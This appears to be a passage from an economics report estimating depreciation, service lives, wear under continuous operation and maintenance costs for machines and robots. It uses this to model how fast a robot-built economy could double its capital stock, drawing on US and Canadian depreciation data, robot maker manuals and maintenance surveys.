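Rapid growth doesn't reduce the share of production needed to replace machines that fail soon after installation, because the fleet has barely grown by the time they fail. If 5 percent of new machines failed almost at once, replacing them would take 5 percent of production at any growth rate. With *b* = 0.8 and long lives for the other machines, this would raise the doubling time from 10.4 to 10.9 months. Even for simple equipment, service life is only an average. *Valuation, Depreciation and the Rate-Base* gives the example of a pipeline, where some sections will need replacing early and others will outlast their expected life.

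Parts of the same machine also wear out at different rates. Suppose a robot lasts 12 years, but its joints, which make up a fifth of its price, last only two. In a fleet that doubles every year, factories would have to make about 33 replacement sets of joints for every 100 new robots, which would cost nearly as much as seven robots. Replacing whole robots at the end of their lives would take only 0.02 robots for every 100 new ones.

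Growth hardly reduces the need to replace parts that last six months. A fleet of constant size would need 1.9 replacement sets per robot each year, and a fleet that doubled every year would still need 1.7. The upkeep a young fleet avoids therefore depends on how much of a machine's value is in parts that outlast several doublings.

A robot economy would also start with machinery that people had built over decades, some of it near the end of its life. If a twelfth of this original stock retired each year, replacements would equal 8.3 percent of the fleet at first, but only about 1 percent after the fleet had doubled each year for three years.

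### When growth slows

The machines in a young fleet still have to be replaced eventually. Suppose a fleet doubles every year until it reaches a billion machines, and its owners then replace only the machines that retire. Half the machines are less than a year old when growth stops. If every machine lasts exactly 12 years, only about 6 percent of the fleet retires in the first eight years. Another 62.5 million machines retire in the ninth year, 125 million in the tenth, 250 million in the eleventh and 500 million in the twelfth.

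With *b* = 0.8, a billion machines could make 800 million in a year, enough to replace the machines that retire even in the worst year. But the fleet includes the factories and tools that make the replacements, and half of those would retire in the same year. Owners would have to start replacing machines early or keep some running past their normal life. If growth had stopped because energy or a material ran short, the same shortage could limit replacements.

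The first wave can lead to others. Takatera reproduces a calculation for a firm that buys one batch of ten-year machines and, like Engels's spinner, spends each year's depreciation on more machines. Its capacity rises to 2.36 times the original by the tenth year, drops to 1.59 when the first batch retires, and climbs to 1.87 by the eighteenth before falling again. The swings shrink, and capacity settles at 1.82. If machines retired at different ages, the peaks would be lower.

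The United States went through a much slower version of this change. Kuznets and Jenks (1961), in *Trends in Total Capital Formation, 1869-1955*, estimated that retirements equalled 25 percent of gross investment in 1869–1888 and 64 percent in 1929–1955. They attributed the rise mainly to a sharp slowdown in investment growth, and partly to military equipment, without which the later figure was 61 percent. They called their retirement estimates rather speculative because, like the robot federation, they applied assumed asset lives to real investment. Their figures therefore show how slower growth raises the replacement share, but not when owners scrapped their machines.

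## Measured service lives and depreciation rates of machines

Few owners report when they scrap a machine, so direct records of service lives are scarce. Sales of used machines are better recorded, and most official depreciation rates are based on resale prices. These rates measure how fast machines lose value, and a machine can lose much of its value long before it stops working.

### From used prices to a yearly rate

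The US depreciation rates go back to work by the economists Charles Hulten and Frank Wykoff, who studied resale prices for the US Treasury around 1980. They had prices for used machine tools, construction machinery and office equipment, and more than 8,000 observations of buildings from a Treasury survey. Comparing machines of different ages in the same year separates the effect of age from that of inflation.

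Used prices understate depreciation because scrapped machines never reach the market. Suppose a factory bought 100 lathes ten years ago for $100,000 each, has since scrapped 60, and could sell the other 40 for $50,000 apiece. Going by the sale prices, a lathe loses half its value in ten years, or 6.7 percent a year. But the original 100 lathes cost $10 million and are now worth $2 million, a loss of 14.9 percent a year. Hulten and Wykoff corrected for this by multiplying each used price by the probability that a machine of that age was still in service. They had to base those probabilities on service lives from a 1942 Treasury tax bulletin and retirement curves from 1935.

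For most of the assets they studied, value fell by a roughly constant percentage each year. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, or BEA, which compiles the national accounts, calculates that percentage as

*δ* = *R*/*L*

where *L* is the service life and *R* is the declining-balance rate, which sets how much of the loss comes early. If *R* is 2, a machine loses twice as much in its first year as it would if its owner wrote it off evenly. Metalworking machinery in car factories has an *R* of 1.96 and a life of 14 years, so it loses 14 percent of its remaining value each year. After five years it is worth 47 percent of its original price, and after 14 years 12 percent.

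Hulten (2008), in *Getting Depreciation (Almost) Right*, explains that depreciation at a constant percentage describes groups of machines rather than single machines. A good lathe does nearly as much work in its fifth year as in its first. But accidents and differences in use and maintenance make some lathes fail long before others, so the capacity of a group declines gradually even if every lathe works perfectly until it fails. The more kinds of machine a statistician puts in one group, the closer the decline comes to a constant percentage.

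In the retirement curve that Hulten and Wykoff used for metalworking machinery, only 2 percent of machines retire during the first half of the average service life. If the average is 14 years, 98 percent are still working after seven years. By then, BEA's depreciation rate has reduced their value by 65 percent. In a young fleet, the rate would therefore greatly overstate how many machines had stopped working.

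### US rates by type of machine

BEA publishes a service life and a depreciation rate for each type of asset, and for some machinery it gives separate figures by industry. The table shows the figures most relevant to an economy that builds its own machines. The last column shows whether Hulten and Wykoff had resale prices for each type.

| Asset | Service life (years) | *R* | Depreciation per year | Resale prices? |
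|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metalworking machinery, car making | 14 | 1.96 | 14.0% | Yes |
| Metalworking machinery, machinery making | 25 | 1.96 | 7.8% | Yes |
| Special industry machinery, car making | 14 | 1.65 | 11.8% | No |
| Special industry machinery, machinery making | 25 | 1.65 | 6.6% | No |
| General industrial equipment, car making | 14 | 1.72 | 12.3% | Yes |
| General industrial equipment, machinery making | 25 | 1.72 | 6.9% | Yes |
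| Electrical transmission and distribution equipment | 33 | 1.65 | 5.0% | No |
| Trucks other than light trucks, most industries | 9 | 1.73 | 19.2% | Yes |
| Factory buildings | 31 | 0.97 | 3.1% | Yes |

Special industry machinery is equipment designed for one kind of production, such as looms. General industrial equipment includes the conveyors and cranes that move materials around a plant.

Service life depends as much on the industry as on the type of machine. Metalworking machinery lasts 14 years in a car factory and 25 in a factory that makes machinery, perhaps because car makers retool when they change models. In the fleet with a gross production rate of 0.8 and running upkeep of 5 percent, shortening the life from 25 years to 14 raises the doubling time from 12.4 to 13.6 months. At a gross rate of 0.25, the same change raises the doubling time from 5.7 to 11.6 years.

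Heavy industry tends to have long-lived equipment. BEA assigns a service life of 27 years to machinery in primary metals, which includes steelmaking, and 32 years to steam turbines. Construction machinery lasts only 10 years and loses 15.5 percent of its value a year, and mining machinery lasts 11 years and loses 15 percent. A fast-growing economy would need a lot of construction and mining machinery.

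A machine can depreciate quickly and still have a long life. BEA gives light trucks a life of 17 years, nearly twice that of the trucks in the table, but both kinds lose about 19 percent of their value a year. A forecaster who knew only the depreciation rates would think they wore out equally fast.

### Old surveys and default rates

Most of the service lives for equipment come from Treasury studies of the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, and those for many buildings from the 1960s and 1970s. BEA holds most of them constant over time, though it acknowledges that they should change with technology and business conditions. It compared its estimates with company book values and found no systematic bias from holding the lives constant, but the comparison covered only 1959 to 1981. The lives are also coarser than the table suggests, because BEA gives metalworking, special and general machinery the same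 life within each manufacturing industry. For example, it assigns 14 years to both a lathe and a conveyor in a car factory.

Many of the declining-balance rates involve judgement too. Hulten and Wykoff had good resale data only for asset types that made up about 55 percent of US spending on equipment in 1977 and 42 percent of spending on business structures. For other types they relied on earlier research and their own judgement. Where they had no data, they used an average rate of 1.65 for equipment and 0.91 for structures. The rates for special industry machinery and electrical transmission equipment depend on the equipment average. BEA's list has no separate line for robots.

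### Faster depreciation in Canada

Canada has better evidence because firms there must answer an annual survey that asks about the assets they sell or scrap, including their age and sale price. Statisticians can therefore estimate survival and loss of value from the same records, without relying on retirement curves from the 1930s. Their estimates use about 52,000 observations from 1985 to 2010. The US figures here differ from those in the previous table because Statistics Canada regrouped the US assets into Canadian categories to compare the two countries' rates.

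| Asset | US rate | Canadian rate |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-assisted process equipment | 16% | 17% |
| Other process equipment | 16% | 16% |
| Motors, generators and transformers | 14% | 13% |
| Tractors and heavy construction equipment | 16% | 17% |
| Trucks and trailers | 22% | 23% |
| Manufacturing plants | 3% | 9% |
| Electric power structures | 2% | 6% |

Production machinery depreciates at nearly the same rate in the US and Canadian data, but Canadian factory buildings lose value three times as fast as American ones. Later work found a larger gap for machinery. When US government economists matched updated Canadian data to American categories, metalworking machinery depreciated at nearly 20 percent a year, compared with about 12 percent in the US accounts for the same machinery outside manufacturing.

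Part of the gap for buildings probably comes from renovation. A factory with a new roof sells for more than one without, so its resale price understates the decay unless the statistician also counts the cost of the roof. Hulten and Wykoff had no data on such improvements, while the Canadian survey includes them. Bokhari and Geltner studied more than 100,000 sales of US commercial property and found that a 25-year-old building lost 3.1 percent of its value a year despite improvements costing another 3.5 percent, for a total of 6.6 percent. Their result makes it less likely that Canada's climate or tax rules explain the difference.

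Canadian researchers have also suggested that the old US building prices included land, which does not wear out. The Treasury survey had asked owners to leave land out, so this explanation holds only if some owners included it anyway. Japan also surveys firms about the assets they dispose of, and has found depreciation rates close to Canada's.

The US economists then recalculated the national accounts, applying the Canadian rates from 1985 onward. This raised estimated depreciation for 2018 by $242 billion, or 11 percent, and lowered the estimated value of the capital stock by $10.4 trillion, or about 40 percent. Buildings and other structures accounted for $8 trillion of that reduction. Estimates of productivity growth hardly changed.

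Depreciation rose so little because the faster rates applied to a much smaller stock. As a share of that stock, depreciation nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.3 percent. But the smaller stock produces the same output, so the gross production rate *a*, which is output per dollar of capital, also rises by about 70 percent. A growth forecast that combined the Canadian *δ* with an *a* calculated from the official stock would therefore nearly double depreciation as a share of output, whereas the revised accounts raise it by only 11 percent. The revision lowers net investment in 2018 from $605 billion to $362 billion, but it shrinks the stock in about the same proportion, so the stock still grows by 2.4 percent a year.

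### Industrial robots

The International Federation of Robotics assumes that robots last 12 years, but there is little evidence for this figure. *World Robotics 2025*, the federation's yearbook (Müller, 2025), traces the support for it to a pilot study of major robot manufacturers in 2000, which suggested that 12 years was conservative and that the true average might be closer to 15. That evidence is about 25 years old and came from the companies that sell robots, not from their users. The federation does not expect to be able to observe the stock of robots directly in the foreseeable future.

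Tax rules set much shorter lives. In Germany, car makers normally write off robots over five years and mechanical engineering firms over six. US tax law also uses five years. Müller thinks these periods underestimate how long robots work, because owners can refurbish them, but expects low-cost robots, which have become more common in recent years, to last less than five years. This figure is also not based on measurement.

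Dividing BEA's average *R* for equipment, 1.65, by these service lives gives rough depreciation rates. A robot that lasts 15 years would lose 11 percent of its value a year, and one that lasts 12 would lose about 14 percent, the same as the machine tools in a car factory. A robot that lasts five years would lose 33 percent.

### Humanoid robots and their hands

Nobody appears to have published a measured service life for a complete humanoid robot, its joint actuators, or its battery in everyday use. Humanoids are too new for anyone to have observed a long service life. If production has kept doubling every six months, as Denain and Rivière estimated, about three-quarters of all humanoids ever made are less than a year old.

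The longest working records for humanoid robots are still short. Digit, made by the American company Agility Robotics, has logged more than 65,000 operating hours at nine customer sites, according to The Robot Report. That total for the whole fleet is about what one robot would log in nine years at 20 hours a day, a fairly ordinary working life for an industrial robot. Techstrong's *Bodies, Brains and the Real World* (2026) gives 1,250 operating hours over about ten months for Figure 02, a humanoid that BMW tried out. A robot working 20 hours a day would log that many in about two months.

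Contracts hint at how long makers expect their robots to last. Black (2026), in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*, reports from Agility's filings that the company has agreed to supply 1,000 of its next Digit robots for three years at $100,000 per robot per year. The materials for the previous model cost $125,000 per robot, so the price would cover them in 15 months if the new model costs about the same to build. But the deals resemble leases, so the three-year term doesn't show that a robot lasts that long or that it fails afterwards. Agility doesn't plan to start delivering these robots until the first half of 2027.

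Users have provided some figures for how long robot hands last. A warehouse robot has to grasp something 8,000 to 10,000 times a day, according to Dong Qinpeng, who leads the development of such robots at the Chinese company Geek+. He told the business news outlet Yicai that hands from the leading makers last only 300,000 to 500,000 grasps. Yicai's article, *人形机器人的寿命短板* (彭, 2026), gives his estimate that such a hand may break after about a month, although his figures work out to one to two months. These are fairly simple hands, with few independently moving joints.

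A manager at another robot company found that hands from Inspire Robots, one of the leading suppliers, broke after lifting five-kilogram loads about 50 times. Inspire replied that this was an extreme case and that its hands had survived up to a million cycles in tests under load. The two figures differ by a factor of 20,000, and neither is an average for hands in use. Dong said that two-fingered grippers last well enough but cannot handle the variety of goods in a warehouse. Geek+ chose a three-fingered hand partly because it leaves more room for durable motors and cables.

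A hand that wears out while the rest of the robot keeps working is a spare part, so its cost belongs in running upkeep (*m*) rather than in *δ*. The manager's company paid less than 10,000 yuan, or about $1,500, for a pair. If a pair lasted a month, each robot would need about $18,000 of hands a year. That is 18 percent of the price of a $100,000 robot, more than three times what the example fleet spends on all its running upkeep. If the hands lasted a million grasps, the cost would fall to about $5,000 a year. Rapid growth would do little to reduce either figure, as with other short-lived parts.

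### A range for a mixed fleet

Calculating a single *δ* for the whole economy requires weighting the depreciation rates of buildings, machinery and robots by their shares of the capital stock. Binder's estimates of their shares of output give rough weights, because most of a fast-growing stock is recent output. They imply a stock of about 55 percent buildings and other structures, 40 percent machinery and 5 percent robots, with the robot share rounded up. The table also shows a mix of 30 percent buildings, 40 percent machinery and 30 percent robots, which might arise if humanoids moved into factories that people had already built.

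| Estimate | Buildings | Machinery | Robots | *δ*, few robots (55/40/5) | *δ*, many robots (30/40/30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3% | 8% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Middle | 6% | 12% | 14% | 9% | 11% |
| High | 9% | 20% | 33% | 15% | 21% |

The low estimate uses BEA's rates for factory buildings and for metalworking machinery used in machinery manufacturing, and assumes robots last 15 years. The high estimate uses the Canadian rate for factory buildings and the later Canadian-based rate for metalworking machinery, and assumes robots last five years. The middle estimate uses a rate for buildings halfway between the two countries' figures, and assumes machinery depreciates about as fast as in an American car factory and robots last 12 years.

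A *δ* of 5 to 15 percent is therefore defensible for an economy made up mostly of buildings and machinery, and the 10 percent used in the examples so far falls within that range. With many short-lived robots, *δ* could exceed 20 percent. Cutting robot lives from 12 years to five adds only one percentage point to *δ* in the mix of mostly buildings and machinery, but six points in the mix with many robots.

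For the fleet with *a* = 0.8 and *m* = 0.05, raising *δ* from 5 to 21 percent lengthens the doubling time only from 12 months to 15. At *a* = 0.25, the doubling time is less than five years with a *δ* of 5 percent and nearly 14 years with 15 percent, and the fleet shrinks at 21 percent. These comparisons hold *a* fixed, so they exaggerate the effect of any high rates taken from the Canadian data, which also imply more output per dollar of capital.

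A forecast that counts working machines needs a lower figure. With the first set of weights, and service lives of 31 years for buildings, 14 for machinery and 12 for robots, about 5 percent of a stock of constant size would retire each year, and a smaller share of a growing one. But all of these lives come from factories on ordinary schedules, and a robot economy would probably run its machines for many more hours a year.

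## Wear when machines run around the clock

Estimates of fast doubling get much of their speed from running equipment for longer hours. In the US data Binder uses, construction runs about 40 hours a week and mining about 46, while power plants and other utilities already run about 140. He estimates that an automated economy would double in 1.2 years at the output factories could sustain in a national emergency, and in nine months if every plant ran all 168 hours of the week. He expects robots to end up between the two, because equipment still has to cool down and worn cutting tools need changing.

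Construction and mining could add the most hours by running machines around the clock, but their machines already have some of the shortest lives. An excavator that lasts ten years at 40 hours a week would last less than two and a half years at 168 hours a week if it wore out only through use.

### Ageing by the year and by the hour

Robot makers schedule some maintenance by calendar time, whether or not the robot runs, and some by operating hours. ABB's *Product manual* (2023) for the IRB 6700, a large factory arm, uses both. ABB expects the gearboxes to last 40,000 operating hours, and the whole robot may need an overhaul at about the same point. A robot that works 50 hours a week would get there in about 15 years, but at 150 hours a week it would take only about five. The cable harness also lasts 40,000 hours in ordinary material handling, but half as long in harsher jobs such as feeding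 a press.

Cables wear out by bending, so the number of movements matters more than the hours. For a smaller arm, ABB's *Product manual* (2018) puts the cable harness's life at two million test cycles, each of which swings every joint through its full range. A robot that completed one such cycle every 30 seconds would reach two million in 6.4 years at 50 hours a week, or in 2.1 years at 150 hours a week.

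Other parts age even while the machine stands still, as steel rusts and rubber seals harden. One type of backup battery in the smaller ABB arm drains only when the power is off, so it lasts longer in a busy robot. It typically lasts three years if the robot is off for two days a week, but 18 months if it is off for 16 hours a day. The main battery of a walking robot, by contrast, wears with every charge.

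Many maintenance jobs are scheduled by both running hours and calendar time. Schneider Electric's *Maintenance Plan* for one of its robots calls for a basic inspection every 150 hours or every week, and a check of bolts and gearbox seals every 1,000 hours or every three months. If each job is due at whichever limit comes first, a robot that goes from 50 to 150 hours a week needs no extra basic inspections. It needs the larger check about eight times a year instead of four, although it runs three times as many hours.

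A robot that reaches 40,000 hours can be rebuilt rather than scrapped. In *IRB 6700*, an ABB sales presentation, Svanström (2014) states that the gears run for eight years on three shifts in ordinary car-body work before they need an inspection or overhaul. The cost of wear falls under running upkeep (*m*) if the owner then rebuilds the robot, and under *δ* if the owner replaces it. Svanström also gives a design target of 400,000 hours between failures, which describes chance breakdowns, not how long the arm lasts. At that rate, about one arm in 50 would break down each year if each ran 150 hours a week.

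### Bearings, gears and the cost of moving faster

The standard formula for the life of a ball bearing is

*L*₁₀ = (*C*/*P*)³ million revolutions

where *P* is the load on the bearing and *C* is the load at which 90 percent of such bearings survive a million revolutions. *L*₁₀ is the life that 90 percent will reach at load *P*. For roller bearings the exponent is 10/3. Dividing the revolutions by the speed gives the life in hours. A bearing that carries a tenth of *C* should last a billion revolutions, which at 500 revolutions a minute is about 33,000 hours. That is 13 years at 50 hours a week and a little over four years at 150.

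Running a bearing for longer at the same speed and load therefore shortens its life in years but doesn't reduce the total work it does. Moving faster causes much more wear. A robot arm that makes the same movement 10 percent faster needs 21 percent more force to accelerate. If that force were the bearing's whole load, the bearing would survive 44 percent fewer movements. Under the same assumption, an arm that moved 10 percent slower would get 88 percent more movements out of its bearings. Robots that work all night would have time to move a little more slowly.

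Many robot joints use strain wave gears, which are compact but have much shorter rated lives than ABB's gearboxes. Harmonic Drive's *Reducer Catalog* gives 10,000 hours for a high-torque series and about 7,000 for the standard series. Oriental Motor's *Service Life* lists between 5,000 and 10,000 hours for motors with this type of gear. A robot running 150 hours a week reaches 10,000 hours in just over 15 months.

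These ratings assume a particular speed and load. A strain wave gear turns on a thin ball bearing, and Harmonic Drive (2019) has customers check that bearing's life when they choose a gear. If the bearing fails first, a joint working at half its rated load could last 80,000 hours instead of 10,000. Engineers can therefore prepare a machine for continuous running by fitting larger gears. Customers of the gear maker SEW-Eurodrive similarly choose gear units with a safety margin that depends on daily running hours and the number of starts and stops, according to *Application service factor*. Larger gears make the machine last longer but cost more, so continuous running lowers the gross production rate instead of raising *δ*.

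How a robot moves also affects how long it lasts. ABB's *Product specification IRB 6760* (2026) lists hard acceleration, collisions and emergency stops among the causes of early gearbox wear. Very small movements can also cause it, because a joint that never turns more than 10 degrees may not spread its lubricant properly. Robots vary enough that a lightly used one sometimes fails before a heavily used one.

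### Tripling a machine's hours

Suppose machines last 14 years at 50 hours a week and each makes a quarter of its own worth in a year, so *a* = 0.25. Running upkeep, mostly parts and consumables, is 5 percent of the stock. If owners run the machines for 150 hours a week, *a* rises to 0.75, and running upkeep is assumed to triple too, to 15 percent. The table shows how fast the fleet grows if people reinvest everything and a constant share of the machines, 1/*L*, wears out each year.

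| Weekly hours and type of ageing | Service life | *δ* | Net growth (*g*) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 14 years | 7.1% | 12.9% | 5.4 years |
| 150 hours, ageing by calendar only | 14 years | 7.1% | 52.9% | 16 months |
| 150 hours, half and half | 7 years | 14.3% | 45.7% | 18 months |
| 150 hours, ageing by use only | 4.7 years | 21.4% | 38.6% | 22 months |

For every 100 machines, the longer hours add 50 machines' worth of output a year but also 10 machines' worth of running upkeep, leaving a gain of 40. Wear then removes an extra 14 machines a year if ageing depends entirely on use, seven if it depends half on use, and none if it depends only on the calendar. Even in the worst case, the fleet doubles three times as fast as before.

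The difference shrinks further if every machine lasts for exactly the lifetime listed in the table. Cutting that lifetime from 14 years to 4.7 then lengthens the doubling time only from 14 months to 15.

### Klarl's fragile robots

Wear did little damage in that example because each extra hour of use did no more harm than the hours before it. In Klarl's model, each extra hour does more harm than the last. Wear is *δ* = *β*^φ/φ, where *β* is utilisation, from 0 for an idle machine to 1 for full use. Using a machine 1 percent more raises *δ* by about φ percent, so wear would be proportional to use if φ were 1, while doubling the use quadruples the wear if φ is 2.

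The same number, φ, also sets the overall level of wear, because *δ* equals 1/φ at full use. A fully used machine loses 67 percent of its value a year if φ is 1.5 and 50 percent if φ is 2, and wear approaches zero as φ rises without limit. Klarl therefore describes a higher φ as making depreciation less sensitive to use, even though a given percentage increase in use then raises depreciation by a larger percentage.

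Owners in the model run their machines harder until the extra output no longer covers the extra wear. In Klarl's central case, where φ is 1.7, his equations imply that machines in full use would produce 52 percent of their own value each year and lose 59 percent to wear, so the stock would shrink even if nobody consumed anything. At the best level of use, about 40 percent, they produce 21 percent and lose 12 percent. After consumption, the economy grows by 4.5 percent a year.

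Klarl compares such economies with a "standard" one and finds that assuming full use overstates output per unit of capital by 40 to 72 percent of the standard figure. In the central case the gap is 60 percent, exactly the share of capacity that owners leave idle. The standard economy is the limiting case in which φ is infinite, so its machines run at full capacity and never wear. It grows by 48 percent a year. The comparison therefore measures the error from ignoring wear altogether, which is larger than the error from using an ordinary depreciation rate for machines that run day and night.

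The result also depends on how productive the machines are. Klarl gets the 52 percent by setting the level of technology to one for convenience. With his wear formula, full use is best once a fully used machine produces at least its own value in a year. Binder's economy would be close to that point with every plant running 168 hours a week, so the case for leaving robots idle is weakest in the fastest-growing economies.

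### Binder's test on US data

In Binder, wear that rises with output cuts yearly growth by about 2.5 percentage points at emergency hours and about 9 at the theoretical maximum of 168 hours a week. Simple arithmetic suggests reductions of about this size. If a stock loses 6 percent a year at today's hours, running it two and a half times as long raises the loss to 15 percent, 9 points more. The 6 percent rate is low because much of the stock is buildings and infrastructure, which depreciate slowly.

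Binder's final growth rates, after construction delays and harder mining, are 59 percent a year at emergency hours and 95 percent at 168 hours a week. If the same wear penalties applied to these rates, the doubling time would rise from 14.1 to 14.7 months at emergency hours and from 8.8 to 9.7 months at 168. Moving from emergency hours to continuous running would add 36 percentage points to annual growth, less 6.5 points for the extra wear.

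The test exaggerates wear because it assumes that buildings age faster when output rises and that machines become obsolete sooner when they run longer.

### How firmly economists have measured the response

Klarl found only a few estimates of φ, none of them for robots. Two for US manufacturing are 1.44 and 1.56, and one for Denmark is 1.7. His upper limit of 2 comes from the confidence interval in Basu and Kimball's *Cyclical Productivity with Unobserved Input Variation* (1997).

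How fast the fleet whose hours tripled would grow depends heavily on φ. If *δ* were 7.1 percent at 50 hours a week and rose with hours to the power φ, the fleet would double in 2.7 years at 150 hours with a φ of 1.44. With a φ of 1.7 it would take five years, hardly better than the 5.4 years at 50 hours, and with a φ of 2 the fleet would shrink. At 1.7, the fleet would grow fastest at about 100 hours a week, doubling in 4.1 years.

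An economy as productive as Binder's could tolerate much more wear. If its machines wore out at 6 percent a year at today's hours and then ran two and a half times as many hours, a φ of 1.44 would cut growth by about 16 percentage points and a φ of 2 by about 32. Starting from growth of 95 percent a year, the economy would still double in 11 to 13 months.

There are good reasons to doubt that the estimates apply to machines that simply run longer. Basu and Kimball infer utilisation from how firms minimise their costs, rather than observing it directly. Factories also stand idle because orders are short or night shifts are expensive, and a model that does not separate these reasons from wear will overstate the cost of wear. In a model like Klarl's, φ must also be above 1, because otherwise firms would have no reason to leave any machine idle. Engineers expect bearings that run longer at the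 same speed and load to wear in proportion to use. Other parts age with time regardless of use, so wear on the whole machine rises less than proportionally.

Klarl cites research showing that the working week of US factory capital lengthened by 25 percent between 1929 and 1976, and by another 8 percent by 1988. Tripling it would be a far larger change, so history is of little help in predicting the effects.

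Sales of used tractors give more direct evidence. Perry, Bayaner and Nixon (1990) compared auction prices with age, hours, size and condition in *The Effect of Usage and Size on Tractor Depreciation*. Tractors with very low yearly use sold at a substantial premium, but heavy use did not greatly reduce the price. The first hours seem to reduce a tractor's resale value more than later ones, the opposite of Klarl's assumption. But auction prices don't measure wear directly, and even a busy tractor works far fewer hours a year than a robot on three shifts.

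It is fairly well established that use has some effect on how fast machines wear out. Bitros (2009) surveyed the evidence in *The Theorem of Proportionality in Mainstream Capital Theory* and found that depreciation and retirement rates change from year to year with utilisation, maintenance and the price of new equipment. The size of the effect for robots is unknown. Klarl suggests estimating it from data on robot stocks, but the International Federation of Robotics' figures assume a 12-year life, so they cannot show whether hard-worked robots wear out sooner. Records of individual machines could show this, and ABB's robots already record their operating hours.

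## What factories spend on maintenance, and what prediction saves

Factory owners can use records of how a machine runs to decide when to repair it, but many factories follow simpler rules. Under reactive, or corrective, maintenance, workers repair a machine after it breaks down or starts making bad parts. Under preventive maintenance, they follow a schedule, like a driver who changes the oil every three months or 3,000 miles. Under condition-based maintenance, they act on measurements, for example by replacing a bearing when its vibration passes a set limit. Predictive maintenance uses such measurements to forecast when the bearing will fail, so that workers can plan the repair for shortly before then. The textbook *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) reserves "predictive" for maintenance based on forecasts, but American survey researchers usually count condition-based work as predictive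 too.

Waiting for a breakdown makes sense for light bulbs, which are cheap and easy to change and damage nothing else when they fail. Thomas and Weiss (2020), in *Economics of Manufacturing Machinery Maintenance*, contrast this with a car's timing belt, which can ruin other engine parts when it snaps. Scheduled maintenance prevents many such failures, but workers also end up stopping machines that are working well and throwing away usable parts. Prediction avoids some of that waste but requires spending on sensors, software and training.

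### Maintenance as a share of replacement value

Maintenance managers usually compare plants by dividing each plant's annual maintenance spending by its replacement asset value, the cost today of replacing its productive capacity. The Society for Maintenance and Reliability Professionals, or SMRP (2023), includes equipment and utilities in that value but not land. A plant that would cost $100 million to replace and spends $3 million a year on maintenance has a ratio of 3 percent.

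This ratio is close to *m* in the growth equation when *K* is the number of machines, because an old machine then counts as much as a new one. If *K* is the depreciated value of the stock, the same spending is a larger fraction of it. At BEA's depreciation rates for metalworking machinery, a fleet of constant size has a depreciated value of about half its replacement value, so spending 3 percent of replacement value means spending about 6 percent of depreciated value.

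SMRP recommends a ratio below 3 percent and puts the best quarter of plants between 0.7 and 3.6 percent, depending on the industry. PNNL's *Best Practices for Equipment O&M*, guidance from a US national laboratory, gives the same target. Typical plants spend more. IDCON's *Technique*, from a maintenance consultancy, reports 1.5 to 6.3 percent for process industries, averaging about 4.5 percent. Materials make up roughly two-thirds of this spending, so cheaper repair labour could remove only about a third of it.

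The ratio varies because some materials and jobs are much harder on machines than others. IDCON's *Maintenance Cost and Estimated Replacement Value* gives the example of two pumps. The one that moves clean water may last for years, but the other moves oil sand, and the sharp grains can grind down its casing in less than a year. For chemical plants, the consultant Ron Moore considers about 2.5 percent very good, according to Reliabilityweb's *Maintenance Costs as a Percent of Asset Replacement Value*. A plant with highly corrosive processes might do well to reach 4 percent, while a simple plant with mild processes might reach 2 percent.

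Mines can be far more expensive to maintain. IDCON reports that the ratio was 18 to 36 percent at 11 sites surveyed by one leading mining company. These figures are second-hand and cover only that company, but even the low end exceeds the roughly 12 percent Moore gives for airlines. Buildings are much cheaper to maintain. In 1990, a committee of the US National Academies recommended that owners of public buildings budget 2 to 4 percent of replacement value for routine maintenance and repair.

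Old US tax rules give a wider comparison. For equipment installed before 1981, firms could choose to deduct a fixed percentage of its original cost each year as repairs, without justifying each expense. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 83-35* (1983) lists these allowances along with a standard life for each industry's equipment. The last column of the table is the annual allowance multiplied by the standard life.

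| Industry | Yearly repair allowance | Standard life (years) | Repairs over that life, as a share of original cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 6.5% | 10 | 65% |
| Oil refining | 7% | 16 | 112% |
| Electronics, including semiconductors | 8% | 6 | 48% |
| Construction | 9% | 6 | 54% |
| Car making | 9.5% | 12 | 114% |
| Machinery making | 11% | 10 | 110% |
| Chemicals | 12.5% | 9.5 | 119% |
| Steel | 18% | 15 | 270% |

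These percentages are higher than *m* would be, because inflation makes original cost lower than replacement value. If equipment prices had doubled since a car maker bought its machines, an allowance of 9.5 percent of original cost would be less than 5 percent of replacement value. The electronics class also covers television cameras and watches as well as chips, so its percentage is a poor guide to maintenance spending in a modern chip factory.

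The allowances were not careful measurements either, as the steel figure shows. The US Treasury set it at 8 percent in 1971. According to Judge Williams's opinion in a tax case between the steelmaker Armco and the government, the Treasury economist who had studied the question knew this was too low. He had worked from tax returns, on which steelmakers reported many repairs under the cost of goods sold. The Treasury later surveyed nearly all the major steelmakers and found that their actual spending was between 11.2 and 17.4 percent of original cost in the years 1971 to 1975. The 18 percent in the table includes a margin for future inflation.

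### The national survey

Thomas and Weiss of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology surveyed American factories because most earlier evidence came from case studies. They received 85 responses and used 71. The survey covered discrete manufacturing, which makes separate items such as machines, vehicles and electronics, along with metals, wood, paper and plastics. It left out oil refining, chemicals, food and textiles. Only three of the 71 plants had 500 or more employees.

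The plants spent an average of 1.8 percent of the value of their shipments on maintaining machinery. Applying that share to the $3.2 trillion these industries shipped in 2016 gives an estimated total of $57.3 billion, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $42.4 billion to $72.2 billion.

The same researchers reached a larger total in *Maintenance Costs and Advanced Maintenance Techniques in Manufacturing Machinery* (2021). They ran 10,000 simulations, each using a random three-quarters of the responses and one of five ways to scale them up to the whole country. The table compares the two estimates.

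| Cost or loss in 2016 ($ billion) | 2020 estimate | 2021 average |
|---|---|---|
| Direct maintenance | 57.3 | 81.6 |
| Extra costs of faults and failures | 16.3 | 15.7 |
| Extra inventory | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Unplanned downtime | 18.1 | 18.4 |
| Defects | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Lost sales | 100.2 | 105.0 |
| Total | 193.6 | 222.0 |

The simulated totals ranged from $87 billion to $471 billion. Most of the difference between the two averages is in direct maintenance, which is strongly affected by one plant that reported spending nearly ten times as much, relative to its shipments, as other plants. The 2020 estimate excludes this plant, and including it would raise direct maintenance from $57.3 billion to $72.2 billion. The later simulations probably included it in many of their random samples.

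The $222 billion is a poor guide to upkeep in a robot economy, because nearly half of it is lost sales. Some of those sales went to other American factories, so the table overstates the loss to the country as a whole. In an economy that puts every machine it can build to work, only total output would matter, not which factory got the order.

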